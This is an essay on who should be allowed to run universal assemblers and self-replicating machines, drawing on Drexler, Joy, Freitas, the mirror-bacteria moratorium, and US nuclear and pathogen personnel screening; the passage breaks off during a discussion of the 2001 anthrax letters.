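# Governing access to universal assemblers and self-replicating machines

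## What universal assemblers and self-replicating machines are

A universal assembler is a proposed machine that could build almost any stable object, molecule by molecule, from a set of instructions. A self-replicating machine is one that can build a working copy of itself. The two ideas are closely tied because a machine that can build almost anything can probably build another of its own kind. Nobody has made a universal assembler, but engineers, chemists and policy writers have argued since the 1980s about who should be allowed to run one. The same question applies on a smaller scale to some existing machines, such as benchtop DNA synthesizers, which make DNA to order in the user's own laboratory, and 3D printers that print many of their own parts.

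### From von Neumann's constructor to Drexler's assembler

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first detailed account of a self-replicating machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine in a stockroom of spare parts, directed by a memory tape. This machine, which he called a universal constructor, could build any machine that the parts allowed if given a description of it. To make it replicate, he added a device that copies tapes and a controller that runs the constructor and the copier in turn, and put a description of all three on the tape. The constructor follows the tape to build a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the duplicate goes into the new machine. The tape is used both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the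 structure of DNA.

So a universal constructor needs almost no extra engineering to replicate itself. Someone only has to supply a tape with instructions for building another one.

K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved the idea from ready-made parts to molecules in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The later edition *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023) starts from the ribosome, the structure in living cells that reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into the protein it specifies. A ribosome is programmable, but it handles only amino acids and can add them only to the end of a chain. Drexler's assembler would have neither restriction. Directed by a tape or a computer, it would hold a workpiece, bring a small reactive molecule to a chosen spot, let the two bond, and repeat. It could use almost any of the reactive molecules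 that chemists use. Assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers.

The term "universal assembler" makes most sense if it means an assembler that someone could program to build almost any stable structure, as opposed to one with a fixed list of products. The word "universal" has caused trouble because it can also suggest the stronger universality of a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), an interview with a grant-making organisation, Drexler said he had never claimed that stronger kind for assemblers, and had written in 1986 that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic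 Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of replicator designs, add that the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation* and nowhere in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992. An assembler that is universal only in the weaker sense still raises the problem of access, because a machine does not have to be able to build everything to build weapons and copies of itself.

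### Replicators and nanofactories

In Drexler's sketch of a replicating assembler, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, one arm and its housing take about a million atoms. Extra arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer bring the total to under 150 million, and Drexler assumes a billion to leave a wide margin. If the device placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. It would still need a source of materials, energy and instructions.

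Where the instructions sit turns out to matter a good deal. For the Foresight Institute, an organisation that Drexler co-founded, Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator by two conditions:

1. The device contains the tools to process materials and build another device like itself.
2. The device contains the design instructions, and the mechanism for interpreting them, that direct the building.

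The tools and the instructions correspond roughly to von Neumann's constructor and tape. A bacterium has both. A machine that takes its instructions step by step from an outside computer has only the tools, so it stops when the signal stops.

A factory that lacks its own instructions is not an autonomous replicator in Jacobstein's sense. Its operator can still multiply it, though, by sending it the instructions to make another factory.

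The nanofactory, which Drexler and his colleagues have favoured since the 1990s, is a factory of this kind. In the debate that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler describes a desktop-sized plant with control computers, conveyors, positioning devices of various sizes and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Phoenix (2003) notes in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single molecular fabricator cannot build anything large enough for people to use. The factory therefore combines the output of a great many fabricators.

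Engineers call the merging convergent assembly. At each stage, machines join eight blocks into one block twice as wide. In Freitas and Merkle's example, a one-metre product comes from 8 half-metre pieces, which come from 64 quarter-metre pieces, which come from 512 pieces an eighth of a metre across, down to inputs about a nanometre in size. This takes about thirty stages, because a metre is a billion nanometres and 2^30 is about a billion. Smaller machinery also cycles faster. If the last stage takes 100 seconds and each earlier stage takes half as long as the one after it, all thirty take less than 200 seconds in total. The working parts stay fixed in place throughout. Jacobstein compares a machine taken out of the line to a light bulb pulled from its socket, which no longer works.

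### How fast copies multiply

Drexler's estimates of copying speed have varied. According to a review of the field by Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* says that production systems could double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. In the 2015 interview, Drexler said a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. One hour is a convenient figure between the two.

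If one factory builds a copy of itself every hour, and every copy does the same, there will be 2^t factories after t hours. That is 1,024 after ten hours, 1,048,576 after twenty and 1,073,741,824 after thirty. If the copies could not copy themselves, the original factory would have built thirty of them in thirty hours.

This holds only if materials and power allow, and at some point they will not. Suppose that each factory weighs a kilogram and takes 100 megajoules to build, the energy per kilogram that Robert Freitas assumes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of runaway replicators. The thirtieth hour alone, which would bring the total to about a billion factories, would then require about 15 terawatts, or roughly three-quarters of humanity's present energy use. No private workshop could get that much power. But the tenth hour, which would bring the total to about a thousand factories,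 would require only about 14 megawatts, which a few large wind turbines can supply. Physical limits would therefore stop the growth long after a regulator would have wanted it to stop.

### Grey goo and deliberate misuse

Grey goo is Drexler's 1986 name for a catastrophe in which tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the biosphere to make more of themselves. Freitas's 2000 study lists what would restrain them: how fast they can spread, how much energy and which chemical elements they need, the heat they give off, the resistance of living ecosystems, and how ready people are to stop them. These factors limit the speed of the disaster but do not make it impossible.

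Drexler came to regard the grey goo scenario as a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarized its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. A free-living replicator has to find its own raw materials and power, carry its own instructions and survive outdoors. A manufacturer gains nothing from these abilities, and so is very unlikely to produce such a replicator by accident while trying to build a factory.

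The remaining risk is that someone builds a runaway replicator on purpose. In the paper's press release, which SpaceDaily reprinted, Drexler conceded that the laws of physics permit such machines, though nobody could build one with the tools available then. The release also warned that talk of grey goo distracted from deliberate abuse of the technology, and an abuser would have easier options than goo. Open Philanthropy's reviewers guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they noted that a nanofactory might let a small group mass-produce weapons cheaply. Phoenix thinks someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually, but he and Drexler both expect other dangers to be more likely and to come sooner. Two scientists with less at stake, the physicist Richard Jones and the neuroengineer Adam Marblestone, also told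 Open Philanthropy that a grey goo catastrophe was distant and perhaps unlikely.

I find no strong reply to this ranking in the literature, 

though it does rest on an assumption about motives. The efficiency argument shows that a sensible manufacturer has no reason to build a free-living replicator, which is no comfort about anyone else. Drexler also wanted molecular manufacturing funded, and so had reasons of his own for wanting the subject dropped. And the argument covers only mechanical devices: mirror bacteria, proposed synthetic cells made of mirror-image molecules, would be free-living from the start.

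### Whether anyone can build one

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes. In a 2001 article, he argued that a machine must control every atom near a reaction site to control the reaction, and that manipulators made of atoms would be too fat to fit there. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such manipulators, and that his machines would position reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place.

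In the exchange that Baum introduced, Smalley changed his argument. He granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that a machine can work without a solvent. Conveyors would bring the reactants together, and holding molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still went wrong, the designer could choose another. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

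The argument about water is the weaker part of Smalley's case. Chemists run many reactions without water, and they grow diamond from gas. In a letter in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler reported that none of the scientists he had heard endorse Smalley's conclusions would endorse this argument for them, though he is not a neutral source. Smalley's claim that only a short list of reactions would work under mechanical control is harder to dismiss. Only experiments can show how many do, and that number determines whether an assembler can be called "universal" even in the weaker sense. If the list is short, an assembler might be a useful machine with a narrow range of products, which would be much easier to govern.

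Outside reviewers have not settled whether such machines are possible. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not trust them to predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions of a real system, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Most of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials.

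Chemists have meanwhile built molecular machines that do parts of an assembler's job. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a molecular ring that travels along a strand, picks up amino acids in the order it meets them and joins them together, much as a ribosome does. In 2017 the group reported a molecular arm that chemists could program to make any one of four variants of a product, whereas a universal assembler could make almost anything. Drexler said in 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although a well-organised effort might conceivably manage it. As of December 2026 nobody has built a molecular assembler, let alone a nanofactory, but nobody has found a fatal flaw in the theory either.

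### Why access is the central problem

Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to process. Jacobstein points out that mature molecular manufacturing could use carbon, which is everywhere. Drexler's list of likely inputs adds hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and he suggests that a nanofactory could take some of its feedstock from the air. Controlling raw materials would therefore achieve little, which leaves only the machines to control. Unlike a reactor, an unrestricted nanofactory could make copies of itself, so anyone who received one could build as many more as they wanted.

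Refusing access has drawbacks too. Jacobstein expects the technology to help with clean water, medicine, energy and poverty, and argues that people barely affected by those problems should be slow to give it up on others' behalf. Guarding existing machines would also not be enough. Drexler thought in 2015 that policies like those for nuclear weapons could probably control access to nanofactories, but that policy at the time offered no effective way to stop someone from developing one independently.

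Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose that n people or organisations each hold an unrestricted machine, and that each has the same probability p of a serious failure in a given year, whether through malice, theft or carelessness. A given holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders are independent of one another, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

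1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure each year. With ten holders, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 1%. With a hundred it is 9.5%, and with a thousand it is 63%. To bring the risk from a thousand holders back down to 1%, each holder's chance of failure would have to be about a hundred times lower. The risk also accumulates over time, so a hundred holders over thirty years face a 95% chance of at least one failure.

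The formula is a rough guide. Holders differ, and the least careful account for most of the risk. They are not independent, since they may buy from the same supplier or share a software flaw. For a given p, these shared weaknesses make it less likely that anything goes wrong, but more likely that many machines go wrong together. The formula also ignores how severe a failure is, and a failure that defenders can contain is very different from one that they cannot. The largest problem arises only with machines that copy themselves, because any holder of an unrestricted one can raise n, which a licensing office would want to keep fixed.

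Proposals for governing such machines differ mainly in whether they rely on people, institutions or the machine itself. Some look for operators with a very small p. Others rely on institutions to keep n low, watch the holders and correct mistakes. Others would build the machine so that even a malicious operator could not make a dangerous product with it. In practice these approaches overlap. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the most effective safeguard would be a nanofactory able to make only a narrow range of products, and that ensuring people build only safe ones would be "mainly an institutional problem".

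## The case for not building them

Most proposals for governing universal assemblers assume that somebody will build one. Relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous, would keep the number of holders at zero. There is some support for this in how small risks add up. Ten careful holders, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure per year, have a 63% chance of at least one failure in a century. People can accept those odds when a failure would destroy only a building, but perhaps not when the failed machine could keep copying itself.

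### Bill Joy's argument

Bill Joy, a co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine. He treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as one problem because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single replicator can become many, so one mistake or malicious act could grow into a catastrophe.

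Joy then asked who could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need none of these, only knowledge, which is easy to copy. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

If Joy was right, licences for assemblers, which he did not discuss, would come too late. A licence would not restrain someone who has the design and some ordinary carbon, because that person needs neither the licensor's permission nor its equipment. After a runaway failure, there may be no chance to write better rules, so control would have to start with the research. Joy also warned that a breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly, unlike the final step of the Manhattan Project, which was large and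 difficult.

Joy rejected defence as an alternative. Drexler had proposed an active shield, an automated system that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease, and that no shield would be ready in time. He concluded that the remaining option was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

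Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, the United States concluded that these weapons would take enormous effort to invent but that others could then copy them easily, so inventing them would mostly help its enemies. The same reasoning fits replicators well. The 1972 treaty that followed is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union joined it and went on making the weapons in secret. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal, so it could do without the biological weapons it gave up.

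Joy's essay said the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020. He also feared that grey goo could escape in a simple laboratory accident. Drexler and Phoenix's later work suggests such an accident is unlikely, but Joy's worry about deliberate misuse still stands.

### Would a ban make things worse?

Robert Freitas, whose study of runaway replicators appears above, gave the most direct reply. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas 2006), he argued that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous. He said the attempt would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences, while less responsible groups carried on.

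A little algebra shows where he and Joy disagree. Let m be the chance that someone causes a disaster if research is open, and b the chance that someone causes one despite a ban. Let s be the share of the harm that defences would prevent if researchers were free to develop them, and suppose that a ban leaves the world with no defences at all. Leaving aside the benefits of the technology, a ban reduces the expected harm only if

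b < m(1 − s)

If defences would prevent 90% of the harm from a disaster, a ban is worthwhile only if it makes a disaster more than ten times less likely. If they would prevent only 10%, the ban has to cut the chance by just over a tenth. Freitas thinks that defences could prevent a large share of the harm and that a ban would barely reduce the chance of a disaster. Joy thinks that defences would prevent almost none of the harm, or even add to it if the shield does damage of its own.

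Neither of them had much evidence about s. Freitas relied on his own earlier conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible with significant effort, but nobody has been able to test a defence because the machines do not exist. He also observed that people have lived with replicators such as bacteria, insects and horses for thousands of years. This offers limited reassurance, because the rest of the biosphere evolved alongside those replicators. Freitas mentions invasive species as an exception, and a newly designed replicator would be more like an invasive species than like the replicators that people are used to.

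He quotes a 2003 interview in which Joy seemed to soften his position and no longer count on everyone to stop. Joy conceded that development of the technologies would not halt on its own, so responsible people needed "a head start".

Freitas also softened his position. In 2000 he had called for an immediate international moratorium on autonomous foraging replicators, machines that find their own materials in the environment and copy themselves. He exempted computer simulations and living organisms, which other rules already covered. In the 2006 article he still wanted a legal ban on replicators that are not safe by design, but with lighter rules for safer machines. He compared this to how governments regulate explosives, where anyone can buy a highway flare, licensed professionals can buy minor explosives, and only a few states may hold nuclear weapons.

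A ban limited to free-living replicators may work where other bans fail, because people have less reason to break it. These replicators have almost no commercial or military value, so a company or an army would lose little by obeying. The ban would also let researchers go on developing defences. A vandal or a blackmailer might still want a replicator. Freitas expected some people to break any ban, so he proposed monitoring to catch them early and putting defences in place beforehand.

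### The cost of enforcement

Drexler had also objected in *Engines of Creation* that only universal policing could enforce a ban, and that police with that much power would be nearly as dangerous as the technology. A ban that covers most countries may give the lead to a country that ignores it. Since the steps towards an assembler look much like ordinary chemistry and biotechnology, inspectors would need to enter a great many ordinary laboratories.

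Joy accepted much of this. He expected enforcement to need inspections like those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", both online and in physical facilities, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered badly for it. He thought avoiding extinction justified these sacrifices, but Drexler disagreed.

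Joy also noted that verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. By that standard, Drexler's objection is strong against a ban on all molecular manufacturing, because so much useful research leads towards it. The objection is weaker against a ban on free-living replicators, which no honest manufacturer needs. It would become somewhat stronger once nanofactories were common, because the owner of an unrestricted one could build a forbidden machine in private.

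### What relinquishment would give up

The loss from a broad ban also depends on what the technology would have done for people. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, made the most systematic attempt to work this out. They considered atomically precise manufacturing, a broader term for building things as an assembler or nanofactory would. They treated its value as the sum of its effects on six areas of life, plus a remainder for anything they had missed, but put no numbers on any of these terms.

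| Area | Verdict | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Positive, modest to moderately large | Cheap goods, but extra wealth adds less to the lives of people who are already rich, and inequality could grow |
| Environment | Positive, very large | Cleaner factories, cheap solar power, removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military affairs | Large effects in both directions, tentatively positive overall | Cheap precision weapons could help states give up nuclear ones, but small groups could build powerful arsenals |
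| Surveillance | Ambiguous | Better detection of terrorists, but also better tools for oppressive governments |
| Artificial intelligence | Negative, possibly large | Faster computers could leave people less time to make advanced AI safe |
| Space travel | Positive, large but not urgent | Lighter and cheaper spacecraft |

Umbrello and Baum tentatively judged the technology's total effect to be positive, because it might largely solve climate change, a well-established danger, whereas its main harms are more speculative. But they acknowledged that either violence by small groups or the effect on AI could make the total negative if it turned out to be relatively large, and they wrote that "no definitive conclusion can be made".

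In 2018 they wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. It has since become much cheaper without assemblers, which shrinks the largest benefit on their list. AI has also advanced very quickly on ordinary chips, so assemblers would probably do less harm by speeding it up.

Their treatment of grey goo is harder to accept. They set it aside as too unlikely to matter, since few people want to destroy all life and those few would probably lack the skill. Yet they defend studying the technology partly by arguing that unlikely scenarios deserve attention when the stakes are high enough, and Joy's argument is about such a scenario. Their assessment counts against giving up molecular manufacturing as a whole, but it has little bearing on a ban on only the machines Joy feared most.

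### Asilomar and mirror bacteria

Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following year researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The pause lasted months, and everyone involved expected it to end.

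Lewis (2009), discussing Asilomar's lessons for nanotechnology, pointed out that the biologists already had their technology. They needed to show that they could use it safely and that the public could trust them to regulate themselves. In his view, self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away, and none of the next decade's basic research depended on rules about escaped replicators. Asilomar therefore supports graded rules better than it supports relinquishment.

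Mirror bacteria are a closer match. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a cell built from the opposite forms. The fear is that it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, because immune systems and natural predators evolved to deal with ordinary molecules and would often fail to stop it.

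On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the group included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, and supported its case with a 299-page technical report. Two of the signatories later wrote for Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be feasible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. This makes the warning more credible, because people seldom argue against their own research programme.

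Institutions responded quickly to the danger of mirror cells, which do not yet exist. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating them, and Ecoticias reports that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at making mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government regulation. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published guidance on the subject. According to Ecoticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), researchers should keep exploring useful mirror molecules but should not make mirror organisms that replicate.

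In 2026, the United States barred federal funding for work on mirror life under a new White House policy on dangerous pathogen research. A Chinese account of the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Restricting privately funded work would need a new law from Congress. The account also says that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

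So far, the halt rests mostly on pledges and funding rules. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. A reliable detector would help authorities find an organism that somebody had already made, but inspectors would need other ways to find a laboratory that was close to making one.

### Why scientists could agree, and whether assemblers are similar

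*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus reports that technical obstacles make a mirror cell impossible for now. So nobody had to abandon a nearly finished organism, no company had a product to protect, and no government had reason to think a rival was about to succeed.

Stopping work on mirror bacteria would also sacrifice little. Their main practical attraction was that they could produce large quantities of mirror molecules for use as drugs, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so a halt would give up a cheaper production method but leave most of the medical research unaffected.

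As with mirror life, agreeing not to build assemblers would disrupt very little work today, because no laboratory is close to building one. But the expected benefits of assemblers are far larger. A government that believed even part of Umbrello and Baum's list would hesitate to give up cheap energy, cheap goods and precision weapons just because other governments promised to do the same. The people who know most about assemblers also mostly advocate them, whereas people who had hoped to build mirror life helped lead the campaign against it.

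A ban on assemblers would also be harder to define than a ban on mirror life. Forbidding the creation of a mirror cell that can live and reproduce is a fairly clear rule, although researchers still have to decide which steps towards it are acceptable. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could enable more people to attempt the whole organism. No comparable rule would separate useful assemblers from dangerous ones, because the same unrestricted nanofactory could make solar panels, weapons or another nanofactory.

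The free-living replicator is the exception because it has a reasonably clear definition, nobody is close to making one, and manufacturers would lose almost nothing by giving it up. Freitas and Drexler both opposed a general ban but supported prohibiting these machines. An agreement modelled on the one for mirror bacteria could plausibly cover them now, while it is still easy to reach, but it would not settle who may run a nanofactory.

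## The case for choosing trustworthy operators

One way to decide who may run a nanofactory is to train candidates, reject the unsuitable ones and keep monitoring the rest, as airlines do with pilots. On this view, a powerful tool is about as safe as the people who run it, so the choice of operators (the people authorized to give the machine its building instructions) would matter more than the machine's design.

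The main reason to rely on trustworthy operators is that they can use their judgment in cases nobody foresaw. A machine with a fixed list of permitted products could not make a new vaccine until somebody updated the list, whereas a sensible operator could start the same day. Any safeguard also seems to need trustworthy people, because somebody has to write the list, hold the passwords and service the locks. Relying on institutions or built-in limits would therefore also require finding reliable staff, though perhaps fewer of them.

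### What each way of choosing selects for

"Trustworthy" can mean skilled, well-meaning or answerable to the public. The usual ways of filling a responsible post favour different qualities.

| Method | Who tends to get the post | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional licence | People with training and a clean disciplinary record | A skilled person can still mean harm |
| State vetting | People with no known crimes, bad debts or disloyalty | Investigators find only what somebody recorded, and the government decides what counts as loyalty |
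| Election | People whom voters like and can later remove | Voters learn little about skill, and removal comes after the harm |
| Lottery | A cross-section of everyone in the draw | Nobody checks skill or intentions |

Licensing works well in medicine and aviation because much of the harm there comes from mistakes. It is less effective against malice, and the exam may even ensure that any malicious operators who pass are competent. State vetting tries to screen out malicious people, but it has to rely on rough signs of malice. The American nuclear system combines vetting with election. Officials vet everyone who handles a weapon, and voters choose the president, who alone can order its use.

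Nobody can apply to be chosen by lottery. This gives lotteries one real advantage, even though they sound like a poor way to staff a dangerous machine. Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million want to run an assembler to do harm. A random draw for 10,000 posts would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of picking even one of them. Now suppose the posts are open to applicants, and 100,000 people apply, including all 300. Choosing at random from the applicants would let in about 30 of the dangerous ones. Vetting would have to keep out all but one in 3,000 of the dangerous applicants to match the lottery.

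This comparison makes the lottery look better than it is, because a winner might be incompetent or might lend the machine to one of the 300. Limiting the draw to licensed people would address the incompetence, but it would also give the 300 a reason to take the licensing exam.

### Products and the technology behind them

For molecular manufacturing, the best-known proposal along these lines is the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. Drafting began in February 1999 at a workshop in Monterey, California, with twelve participants, including Drexler. The *Guidelines* recommend that anyone be able to have the products of molecular manufacturing, except those that endanger global security, but that developers share the technology that makes them, whenever possible, only with "responsible actors that have agreed to use the Guidelines".

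The drafters did not explain how to recognise a responsible actor. They relied mostly on incentives. Insurers could offer discounts to developers who certified their compliance, and those who refused would, if possible, lose access to markets and intellectual property. Later versions might add laboratory certification and random inspections. The drafters modelled this approach on the rules that American biologists adopted for recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories continued to follow voluntarily.

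Freitas and Merkle, who both helped draft the Guidelines, report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex was the first corporate supporter. Both were Zyvex scientists, and the company's president praised their part in the work, so Zyvex's support is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would respond. The president also wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines. A pledge would at least make expectations clear, but it would not keep out people willing to lie.

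In 2004 the Foresight Institute published a fourth version, built around scorecards on which developers, companies and governments rate their own compliance. This version also extended open access beyond products to special-purpose machines that cannot replicate, unless a particular machine posed a specific risk. Only self-replicating capability stayed restricted.

Neither rule clearly covers a general-purpose nanofactory that takes its instructions from an outside computer. Such a factory does not count as self-replicating, but it is not special-purpose either. Its operator could still use it to build weapons or a second factory.

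Both versions include a warning that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who disobeyed it. The same arithmetic applies to responsible actors, because if 99.99% of 10,000 operators deserve their access, one operator still has access without deserving it.

### How the United States screens people who handle nuclear weapons

Armed forces have had to solve a similar problem for decades. The American answer is the Personnel Reliability Program, which covers military staff, civilians and contractors who work with nuclear weapons or with the systems that control them. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual that officials last amended in 2022, certification goes roughly as follows:

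1. The unit identifies the posts that need certified people and keeps their number to a minimum. A post is usually "critical" if its holder has both access and technical knowledge, as missile crews do. It is "controlled" if the holder has access without that knowledge, as crane operators do. Clerks and cooks need no certification.
2. Investigators look into the candidate's background. A critical post requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance and a controlled post requires Secret. Investigators repeat the check every five years.
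3. Medical staff screen the candidate's health records and arrange an evaluation if the records are inadequate.
4. The certifying official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person.
5. The candidate takes drug tests and has to show potential for the technical work.
6. The certifying official decides, using what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment".

After that, certifying officials must still observe their people often, and everyone in the programme must report problems in themselves and their colleagues. An official can suspend somebody for up to three months at a time and a year in total. To remove a person altogether, the official gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a reviewing official checks the decision.

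Officials do not have to prove that anyone is dangerous. The programme automatically disqualifies anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, and anyone in whom the certifying official has lost confidence. It therefore removes some people who would never have done any harm, and its designers evidently accepted this.

### The two-person rule

Besides certifying people, the programme applies a two-person rule, which *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes as the most important part of procedural security. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The US Air Force's *AFI 91-104* adds that they must be able to notice promptly, and requires units to mark out "no-lone zones"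 where nobody may work alone. In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce the rule. A launch needs two keys, which are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Commanders also may not pair two people who hold only interim certification.

If each of two people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting something terrible in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that both would attempt it would be one in a million. Real pairs will not do this well, because a partner might be fooled, frightened, asleep or a close friend. If partners fail to stop one attempt in ten, a two-person rule makes any given attempt ten times less likely to succeed, rather than a thousand. That is still a large gain, and the rule does not depend on knowing what the operators intend.

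The two-person rule would be harder to apply to an assembler. Work on a warhead follows a known procedure, so a trained partner can see a wrong step. An assembler's operator sends it a design, which might be new and might contain billions of parts. The partner would have to work out what the product could do before the machine built it. Two people would struggle to supervise a machine that can build almost anything, though they could quite easily supervise one limited to a short list of familiar products.

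### How the United States screens people who handle pathogens

Dangerous pathogens are closer to assemblers than warheads are, because they multiply and because civilian scientists have good reasons to work with them. The United States regulates the worst of them, such as anthrax and smallpox, as "select agents". Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an inspection service within the Department of Agriculture. Nobody may have access to a select agent without a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* and the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describe the steps:

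1. The laboratory's responsible official sends the worker's name to one of the two agencies.
2. The agency issues an identifying number for the worker, which the responsible official passes on.
3. The worker fills in a form, the responsible official signs it, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with two sets of fingerprints.
4. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, terrorism and court records, as well as mental health records from the armed forces and the Department of Veterans Affairs.
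5. The analysts compare what they find with a list of categories in law. These include people under indictment or with a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and members of terrorist organisations.
6. The FBI reports the result to the agencies, which grant or deny access.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* limits approval to three years and allows a rejected worker to appeal. Between assessments, the FBI receives an automatic alert if an approved worker is arrested.

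The Federal Select Agent Program describes this check as "an electronic records check". It involves no interview or medical examination, unlike the certification the Department of Energy requires for its own nuclear workers. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, these workers take a psychological test and have a semi-structured interview before certification, then have another interview at each renewal and another test every third year.

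The records check rejects few people. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%. In 2024 it restricted 18, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. The low rate alone doesn't show whether few dangerous people apply or whether most of those who do have no record for an analyst to find.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In February 2010 the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* named the culprit as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and concluded that he had acted alone. If so, he was an insider, someone who misuses authorised access.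 But Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence.

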